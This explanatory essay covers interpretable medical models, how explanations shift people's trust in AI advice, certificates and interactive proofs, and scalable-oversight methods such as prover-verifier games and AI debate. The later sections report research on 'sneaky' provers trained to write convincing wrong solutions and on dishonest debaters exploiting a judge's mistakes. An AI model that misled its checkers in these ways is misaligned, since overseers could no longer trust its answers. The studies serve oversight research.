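The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. So they chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

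Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients with a method that was both readable and accurate. It calculates a risk score as a sum:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for some pairs of factors

Doctors can view each f as a graph. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of dying, so one extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The age graph, for example, gives −0.27 to patients under 50 and about +0.35 to patients aged 86. Leaving aside the terms for pairs, that difference of 0.62 means the older patient's odds of dying are about 1.9 times as high, other things being equal.

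A doctor can see from the asthma graph that asthma lowers the score, and can set that term to zero or redraw its graph. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. These patterns had gone unnoticed in the earlier project, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that they have a similar cause. Making the model readable did not make it less accurate in this comparison. On the measure described above, it scored 85.8 per cent, compared with 84.3 for logistic regression and 84.6 for random forests, a popular method that is hard to read.

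The readable model showed people that it used asthma in its predictions, but it did not explain why asthmatic patients survived. People recognised the danger because they knew something about asthma and how hospitals treat it. The case also shows a weakness of robustness analysis. The rules, the logistic regression and the later model all agreed about asthma because they were trained on data from patients who received the same care.

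London discusses this case and denies that the model was biased. It correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and hospitals could use it to find groups of patients who need more care than they currently get. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the original model is correct for an insurer's purposes but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. London would restrict each system to the uses it has been tested for. That would have protected asthmatic patients if someone had noticed that deciding whom to send home was a different use from predicting deaths, and the readable model gave people a way to notice this.

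They could also have noticed this without reading the model. Someone could give an opaque network the same patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the predictions. The pneumonia records contain 46 factors, so testing each one would be easy. Testing combinations is harder, because 46 factors form 1,035 pairs. A larger hospital dataset in the same paper has 3,956 factors, which form about 7.8 million pairs. A computer could run the comparisons, but somebody would still have to judge which results looked dangerous.

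### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between kinds of case. Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 98 per cent of familiar cases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of its cases are unfamiliar. Out of 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Kind of case | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| Unfamiliar | 200 | 120 | 80 |
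| All | 1,000 | 904 | 96 |

The system is right 90.4 per cent of the time, but five-sixths of its errors are in unfamiliar cases. Its overall accuracy also depends on how many of the cases are unfamiliar. If only one case in twenty were unfamiliar, the system would be right 96.1 per cent of the time. If a clinic adopted it because of that figure, but half the clinic's patients were unfamiliar cases, it would be right 79 per cent of the time.

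Now suppose that each answer comes with an explanation that lets doctors tell whether the case is unfamiliar. They can set the 200 unfamiliar cases aside and rely on the system for the other 800, where it is right 98 per cent of the time. If doctors working alone get 85 per cent of the 200 right, overall accuracy rises to 95.4 per cent. If they get fewer than 60 per cent right, overall accuracy would be higher if they kept the system's answers.

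If the system reliably warned doctors that a case was unfamiliar, they would set aside the same 200 patients and get the same results without any explanation. AlphaFold's confidence scores work roughly like this. Even an imperfect warning can help. One that caught 90 per cent of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of familiar ones would leave the system 780 cases, and it would be right in about 97 per cent of them.

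But the warning has to respond to the right kind of unfamiliarity. Sending asthmatic patients home would have been new, but a program that compared each new patient with the training records would have raised no alarm, because those records already included asthmatic patients.

### Other reasons for wanting explanations

People want explanations for other purposes too. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, likens using opaque theories in science to playing chess with an engine, where people trust a move because the engine wins. He worries that scientists would find it harder to detect errors in such theories, draw new hypotheses from them by analogy, and know when they fail.

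People can find many errors without an explanation by comparing answers with the truth or, in mathematics, by running a formal checker. They can often correct errors without one too, such as by retraining a network on cases it got wrong. Explanations are most useful for errors that nobody suspects and nobody can safely test for. Even then, people can probe the system with altered inputs. An explanation can help them catch a wrong answer, but it can also persuade them to accept it.

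A result is harder to extend without an explanation. In 1950 Lawrence Craven, a doctor in California, proposed using aspirin to prevent heart attacks, about two decades before John Vane discovered how the drug works. Craven had noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum after having their tonsils out bled heavily, and he knew that blood clots can block the heart's arteries. His partial explanation, that aspirin hinders clotting, was enough to suggest a new use. People can also extend results by trial and error or by asking a machine for the next one, but to do it by their own reasoning, they probably need at least some explanation.

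Whether someone needs an explanation to contest a decision depends on their complaint. A patient who thinks a system was wrong to send them home can ask for a second opinion or another test without knowing how the system works. A loan applicant who suspects that a bank's system counted their ethnicity against them needs to know what produced the refusal. A faithful explanation would tell them, but an auditor might also find out by resubmitting the application with one detail changed. London's strict limits on a system's use would protect patients as a group, but would do less for an individual with a complaint like the loan applicant's.

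People can usually hold someone responsible without explaining the machine. Anaesthetists were responsible for the doses they gave long before anyone understood how anaesthetics work, and a hospital can be responsible for using a system it never tested. Explanations help more with dividing the blame, for example between a developer who used misleading records and a doctor who ignored a warning. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a system's reasoning can still help clinicians justify their decisions. This is true when the explanations point to facts that support the decision, but an approximation is weaker evidence of what the system did.

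The need for an explanation may also depend on how much a system does on its own. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Keeping people able to direct science

In their October 2026 framework, Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. They think people should use its answers, but point out that a world that relied on the oracle could not carry on if it lost it. They assume that AI is more accurate than human researchers at the core tasks of science, so their argument doesn't depend on machines' current mistakes.

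One proposal sets two conditions for delegating a research task to AI. First, the scientific community must keep the ability and skills to understand, defend and contest the results independently. Second, people must keep deciding which questions matter and what the findings mean for them.

Heidari and Mohseni call a result verified but not understood if it has passed accepted checks but nobody can explain it. They think people may still use such a result, so they largely agree with London about lithium, but they want authors to disclose when an argument relies on one. They would give priority to explaining the results that would do the most damage if they failed and the results that many others depend on. In exceptional emergencies, they would let researchers skip the work of understanding even in the research itself, if a democratic process approved this and the researchers disclosed it.

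They want people to understand science partly because understanding is valuable in itself. For anyone who agrees, nothing else can replace it. They also argue that people need a check on AI that doesn't rest wholly on AI. People who understand the results can provide that check, but so can experiments and a proof checker that is independent of the prover.

Their remaining reason is that a society can't govern itself if it can't contest what it relies on. A government can decide to fund research on depression without knowing how lithium works, so self-government doesn't require an explanation of every result. But if people understood hardly any science, they would struggle to see what their options were, and would probably approve whatever the machines proposed. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep much of science understood, but a weak reason to reject any particular unexplained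 result. Heidari and Mohseni also accept that resources spent on explaining results that already work can't go towards finding new ones.

### Whether experts become more valuable

If machines produce many results that people can't read, demand may grow for those who can interpret them. The economist Filipe Campante bases this argument on an experiment that he and three colleagues ran with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some readers tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, while a control group saw only real ones. The first group then reported less trust in news from many sources, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but they visited the newspaper's site more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

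In Campante's explanation, a source's value depends on how much worse off people would be without it. Suppose readers can correctly judge whether a picture is real 90 per cent of the time alone and 95 per cent of the time with a newspaper's help. If better fakes reduce those figures to 50 and 80 per cent, the newspaper has become less reliable, but its help now raises readers' accuracy by 30 percentage points instead of 5. Campante expects mathematicians who can work out what a machine's proof does to become more valuable in a similar way. He answers the objection that people don't need to understand something that works by saying that they would then need experts to test whether it works.

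The comparison fits OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper better than it fits formally checked code. Readers of the newspaper couldn't easily check for themselves which pictures were real, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the code by running Lean. That reduces the need for experts to confirm that a proof is correct, but experts are still needed to explain what the formal statement means and what else the ideas in the proof could be used for. Higher demand for a newspaper also doesn't show that its readers came to believe fewer false things.

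## How explanations change what non-experts believe

People who ask an expert what a machine's result means still have to decide which expert to believe. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice knows too little to rely on their own opinions about the subject. He considered five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
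- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who assess experts think of them, including credentials such as degrees
- signs of bias or a financial interest
- their past records

### When the expert is a machine

A novice can use an argument directly, by accepting its premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. This is hard with experts' arguments, because many of the premises are "esoteric", Goldman's term for claims whose truth a novice can't judge. But a novice can also judge how well the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never has an answer, the first probably knows more. Goldman thinks quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too.

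The direct use of an explanation works equally well when it comes from a machine, since anyone who can follow the keypad algebra can accept it from a chatbot. Judging the performance works much less well. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and emphasised the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal". Suppose half the proofs that reach a journal are sound, and that 80 per cent of the unsound ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones read badly. An editor can then be 82 per cent confident that a proof that reads well is sound. If every author uses AI to polish the writing, so that all the proofs read well, that falls to 50 per cent. Tao thinks that making AI systems write their proofs in a formal language would solve most of the problem, but nobody can do the same for medical advice.

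Agreement between experts counts for less if they aren't independent. Suppose someone is undecided about a yes-or-no claim and asks a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. A "yes" is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so their confidence should rise to 80 per cent. By Goldman's argument, a "yes" from a second model then multiplies the odds by

P(second yes | first yes, claim true) / P(second yes | first yes, claim false)

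If the second model is equally accurate and its errors are independent, this ratio is also 4, and confidence rises to 94 per cent. If the second model always repeats the first one's answer, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 80 per cent. If the second model agrees with probability 0.9 when the first is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, the ratio is 1.5 and confidence rises to 86 per cent. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share many mistakes.

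In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that agreement without independence isn't always worthless. For example, if people choose carefully which expert to follow, their agreement with that expert might count for something, because their choice is evidence that the expert is good. This doesn't apply to two copies of a model, since their agreement doesn't come from such a choice.

For a machine, exam scores and outside evaluations can take the place of degrees, although a good score means less if the machine makes mistakes that the exam's designers didn't expect. The novice should also ask who ran the evaluation. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A company selling a model likewise has an interest in how good it looks.

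Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust the expert. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see it happen, and so learn that the astronomer was right. Such evidence is even easier to collect for machines, because researchers can give a model thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon. But the record covers only the kinds of question they asked, and the developer may replace the model with a new version that has no record yet. Most people who consult a chatbot see its explanation but not its record, and they have to judge how much the explanation has taught them.

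### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

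Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. It also occurs with bicycles. When other researchers asked people to draw one, some drew the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

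*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found in three preregistered studies that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation that people discover specific gaps when they try to explain something. Failing at one explanation may instead make them more modest about everything. If so, a drop in someone's rating is weak evidence about what they understood, and asking them about the mechanism is a better test.

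*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. It predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

People can also find an explanation satisfying when it explains nothing. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological findings with good or bad explanations. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits known to be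 involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't help explain the finding.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made novices and students rate bad explanations higher. It did not have this effect on experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when it was added.

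*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise, but it did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing.

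In classes between 2008 and 2022, 887 students rated only the curse-of-knowledge example, on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, so the jargon seems to have lowered the rating in this example. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between examples as between good and bad explanations, so generalising from one example is risky.

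Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect. The effect was stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found an argument or on their verdicts in mock trials. Irrelevant neuroscience therefore seems to change people's feeling of understanding more than their beliefs.

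*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that 322 participants were more satisfied with longer explanations and with ones containing neuroscience, and that neither effect accounted for the other. When 255 people compared a good and a bad explanation side by side, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Brain pictures are less persuasive than people once thought. Michael et al. (2013) combined earlier data with ten new experiments and found that pictures had little or no influence on whether readers agreed with an article. They also mention a study in which meaningless mathematics raised people's ratings of research abstracts, which is closer to reading a machine's proof.

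According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that list more causes or that give the phenomenon a label that adds no information. A language model can write explanations with all of these features as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

### Whether scientists have the same illusions

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Nature* that scientists who rely on AI are vulnerable to three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it, a version of the illusion of explanatory depth. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those suited to AI tools. They may also think the tools are neutral, although the tools reflect their data and their designers' choices. Messeri and Crockett worry that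 science could produce more while understanding less, without anyone noticing.

This warning is based largely on research about people in general, and it does not measure how often scientists are mistaken. The experts in the original neuroscience experiment were not fooled by jargon, but some of the experienced academics in the German replication gave high ratings to explanations that were only restatements. Every scientist is also a non-expert outside their own field. Long before scientists used chatbots, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued that the illusion may affect scientific thinking.

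Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every scientific explanation is incomplete. Scientists who treat their explanations as provisional can be aware of the gaps, and Heck recommends finding them through preregistration (publishing predictions and planned analyses before seeing the data) and formal modelling, which requires scientists to state exactly what their explanation implies. A biologist who feels that AlphaFold has taught them why a protein folds could test this by predicting the effect of a particular mutation without AlphaFold.

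### Advice from AI systems

Unlike the neuroscience experiments, which measured satisfaction, experiments on AI advice measure what people do with an explanation when the answer may be wrong. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from AI systems that were about as accurate as the people themselves. People judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

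Language models give explanations by default. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how these explanations affect people's confidence in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, so the answers were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. The 301 participants read each question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

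In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. In the second, 179 people read versions with three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with doubtful language for low-probability answers, people's estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling which answers were right.

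Those models are now old, and better ones give fewer wrong answers for people to overestimate. But people still find it hard to discount bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a consistently unhelpful model persuaded people 61 per cent of the time when they weren't confident in their own answer. This fell to 21 per cent, not significantly above chance, only when people were already very confident and had feedback that the model was unhelpful. In the last trials without feedback, models changed the minds of 89 per cent of people with low confidence and 44 per cent of those with high confidence. People were less willing to follow human advisers, and even helpful ones persuaded them less often than a language model of mixed quality did.

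Explanations can also appear to improve judgement when they only make people agree with the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. It was 61.8 per cent with the AI's overall advice alone, 63.9 per cent with explanations added, and 66.9 per cent when people also saw separate advice based on each type of data. But the groups differed in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

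An explanation can help people make more correct decisions without making them any better at spotting errors. Suppose an adviser is right in 75 cases out of 100, and people follow 60 per cent of its advice at random. They rightly follow 45 pieces of advice and rightly reject 10, so they decide correctly in 55 cases. If an explanation leads them to follow 80 per cent of the advice, still at random, they rightly follow 60 and rightly reject 5, which raises the total to 65. If the adviser were right only half the time, following more of its advice at random would not improve their decisions.

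People's habits also affect what they believe. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a language model for quizzes, summaries and trip planning while researchers planted plausible misinformation in its answers. Those who relied on the model too much often didn't read the task properly and copied whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over the false information but still accepted it.

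### When explanations help

People may over-rely on AI because they judge that checking its advice is not worth the effort, rather than because of a fixed weakness. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested answer easy to check. They did little when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept wrong advice.

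Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how long the check takes and how much time it saves. Suppose an assistant is wrong in one case in ten, and each error wastes 20 minutes of the user's time. A check that catches every error saves an average of two minutes per case. Checking isn't worthwhile if the only way to do it is to spend five minutes redoing the task, but it becomes worthwhile if an explanation reduces the check to one minute.

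A 2026 experiment found that explanations can improve judgement on LSAT questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares four kinds of help:

| Help with LSAT questions | Right overall (%) | Agreed when the AI was right (%) | Right when the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Answer with probabilities | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
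| Answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 72.5 | over 87 (calculated) | under 50 |

The first three rows are consistent only if the AI was right about 60 per cent of the time. So only the people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. They agreed with more of its correct answers and corrected more of its errors, so they weren't just following its advice more often. But when the AI was wrong, they still got more than half of the questions wrong. The study also appears to have been small, with perhaps 20 people in each group.

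LSAT questions are a favourable case for explanations, because everything needed to answer them is on the page and a reader can check each step against it. But readers could check the experts' explanations in the same way, and those helped much less. Participants rated the language model's explanations as clearer, so an explanation may have to be easy to check, not just possible to check.

In a review of such experiments, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld concluded that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, whether or not they spell out the system's reasoning. This fits the maze results, and it means that even a faithful explanation isn't enough if the reader can't test it. Their claim and the experiments suggest that an explanation helps non-experts tell right answers from wrong ones if they can use it to test the answer by their own reasoning, the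 test takes less effort than finding the answer themselves, a wrong answer would usually fail the test, and they have a reason to bother.

The last part of the test is easy to overlook. Readers can see that a suggested route through a maze is wrong when it runs into a wall. But an explanation of a historical event can be false even if it is clear, quick to read and consistent with everything the reader knows.

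In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people became better at spotting errors, even though they couldn't verify anything, because the wording of the explanations expressed how confident the model was. This may not contradict Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer, since a bare probability might have had the same effect. Such a signal is useful only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Non-experts have to take that on trust, which they don't need to do with an explanation they can check.

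Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes a system's answer easy to verify. For example, a bank employee can check that a lending system lists an applicant's income and debts correctly, and may agree that they are good reasons to refuse a loan. But neither check shows whether this applicant would have repaid it.

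## Explanations designed for non-experts to check

To write 8,633 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, a person can try dividing it by each prime number in turn. The first that works is 89, the 24th prime. Someone who hears that 8,633 = 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. For a product of two ten-digit primes, the same search could take over 400 million divisions, but checking the answer takes a hundred single-digit multiplications and some addition.

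The pair 89 and 97 is a certificate, a piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly by a fixed procedure, no matter who supplied it. It easily meets the condition from the studies of AI advice, because checking the pair takes less work than finding it, and a wrong pair fails the check. A formal proof is also a certificate, but it is often so long that only a program such as Lean can check it.

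Many claims have no such certificate. A delivery company can show that a van can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 kilometres by giving a route, and anyone can add up the distances. But if the company claims that no route is that short, nobody knows a general way to back up the claim with evidence that is quick to check. Forecasts are even harder to check, because the event that would confirm them hasn't happened yet.

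### Questioning a stronger prover

In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a much weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, and asking questions can sometimes replace the need for a certificate.

Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a machine with a camera claims that the balls are different colours. The person can test the claim like this:

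1. Show the machine one ball in each hand, then hide both behind their back.
2. Toss a coin where the machine can't see it, and swap the balls if it lands heads.
3. Show the balls again and ask whether they have changed hands.

If the colours differ, the machine can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, it can only guess, so a false claim passes 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Computer scientists call these two properties completeness (a prover with a true claim can convince the verifier) and soundness (no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted).

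The same method works for some claims that have no known short certificate. One is the claim that two diagrams of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the diagrams, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which diagram it picked.

These guarantees depend on a careful verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, which people don't do. Suppose the colour-blind person skips the coin toss and unknowingly swaps the balls 70 per cent of the time. A machine that always answers "swapped" would then get a false claim through 20 rounds about once in 1,250 attempts. A more basic limit is that somebody has to devise a protocol for the question at hand, and nobody has one for checking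 whether a diagnosis is right.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

For answers in ordinary language, developers can instead train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school maths problems and GPT-4-family models. They first trained a model only to get the answers right. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

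Their alternative builds on the prover–verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The prover is a large model, and the verifier is a model built with roughly a thousandth of the computation. The verifier reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, and its instructions determine whether those solutions should be correct (the helpful role) or incorrect (the sneaky role).

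A program compares each answer with the known one. The reward then depends on how the solution's score compares with the average score of other solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- average or below: −1
- above average by v, with an answer that suits the role: +v
- above average by v, with an answer that doesn't suit the role: −v

A convincing wrong solution therefore earns v in the sneaky role and loses v in the helpful role.

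In each round of training, the researchers train a verifier on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions, then train the prover against it. They add the prover's new solutions to the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Both models start afresh each round, and only the data change.

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), illustrates how the sneaky solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 gave 5 times 9 as 36. By round 3 the arithmetic was right, but the solution made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which put her father at 75.

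To test whether the training also helped people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correctness as on solutions from the starting model. On the helpful prover's solutions, their accuracy improved from round to round and ended about as high as it had been with the starting model, although the prover was now much better at maths.

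The test is weaker evidence about deliberate deception because its incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes. People judged the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot with ten contractors, whose accuracy fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, and practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. But if the decline is real, the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that is better at fooling people.

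Training for readable solutions also made the model less accurate than training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the method kept about half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 per cent for the model trained for readability and 80 per cent for the one trained only for correctness.

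Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to be right, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. If that answer was wrong, the training penalised a convincing rewrite. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time, the translated solutions 56.9 per cent, and a single model trained in much the same way as Kirchner's 22.3 per cent. Part of that gap may exist because the single model had no room to reason before it wrote its proof. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

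Other researchers have kept the verifier fixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes one such method, Self-Proving Models, in which a model learns to convince a hand-specified verifier. As in a classical interactive proof, the verifier has to resist every possible prover, so the method suits only questions for which someone can write such a verifier.

### Narrowing a debate to one step

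In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different way to help a weak checker. Two equally capable systems compete by arguing for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner.

One of their examples is the game of Go. The claim that the first player can win from a certain position has no short proof, because a proof must include a good reply to everything the opponent might do. But two strong players who disagree about the claim can settle it by playing the game from there. The judge needs to know only the rules, and sees just one of an enormous number of possible lines of play. If both sides play perfectly, the result shows who was right.

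An argument can work in a similar way. Suppose one system presents an argument with 1,000 steps and another claims that it contains an error. The critic has to say whether the error is in the first 500 steps or the last 500, then keep halving the range until one step is left. This takes ten rounds. The judge then checks that step, and the critic wins if it is wrong and loses if it is sound. At ten minutes a step, the judge spends ten minutes checking instead of 167 hours. An argument with 17 million steps, the number of lines in the Riemann proof, would take 25 rounds.

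Halving fails when the critic can tell that an argument is wrong but nobody can locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a modified form of debate to address this problem. The judge also depends on the critic's ability. When the disputed step turns out to be sound, the judge learns that this critic found no error, which is good evidence only if the critic would probably have found one if there were one. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors.

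Some theoretical results on debate are encouraging. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that any problem a debate can settle in principle can be settled by one in which the number of places the judge has to look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected score, even with limited computing power. But these results assume that the judge applies the rules correctly. If the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly, a dishonest debater can exploit it.

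### What the judges in the experiments lacked

In most experiments the debaters just write short speeches and don't have to narrow the dispute to one step. The experiments also put the judge at a disadvantage in different ways, which affects how much we can learn from them about non-experts.

In the early debate experiments, judges were often at a disadvantage only because they had less access to a text. The debaters had read a story, and the judge had to answer questions about it without seeing all of it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help judges. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Akbir Khan and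 colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models helped both people and weaker models, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate.

These tests are weaker than they may seem, because the judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. Much of the evidence in such debates is verified quotations, which anyone can understand. But a non-expert can read every page of a technical argument and still be unable to judge it. In 2024, another group tested debate without hidden text, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

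Carro and colleagues instead chose judges who lacked knowledge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one defending each statement, and each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges, recruited online, picked a statement before and after reading a debate. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

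With debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which fits 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but some of it may not reflect better understanding, because the judges started below 50 per cent and would have improved even if the debate had left them confused and guessing at random. On its own, 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance.

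Results from another group in the study make it more likely that the effect is real. Reading a debate, before any discussion with others, raised this group's accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent. Across both groups, judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading a debate, which is better than guessing. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but these were only about a quarter of all judgements. Discussion did not improve accuracy further. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them, so some of the supposed errors may not be errors.

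*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports higher accuracy on controversial factual claims, with human judges reaching 70.1 per cent after a debate. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds reached up to 78.5 per cent. But Carro and colleagues say the human judges in that study were more accurate to begin with and improved less.

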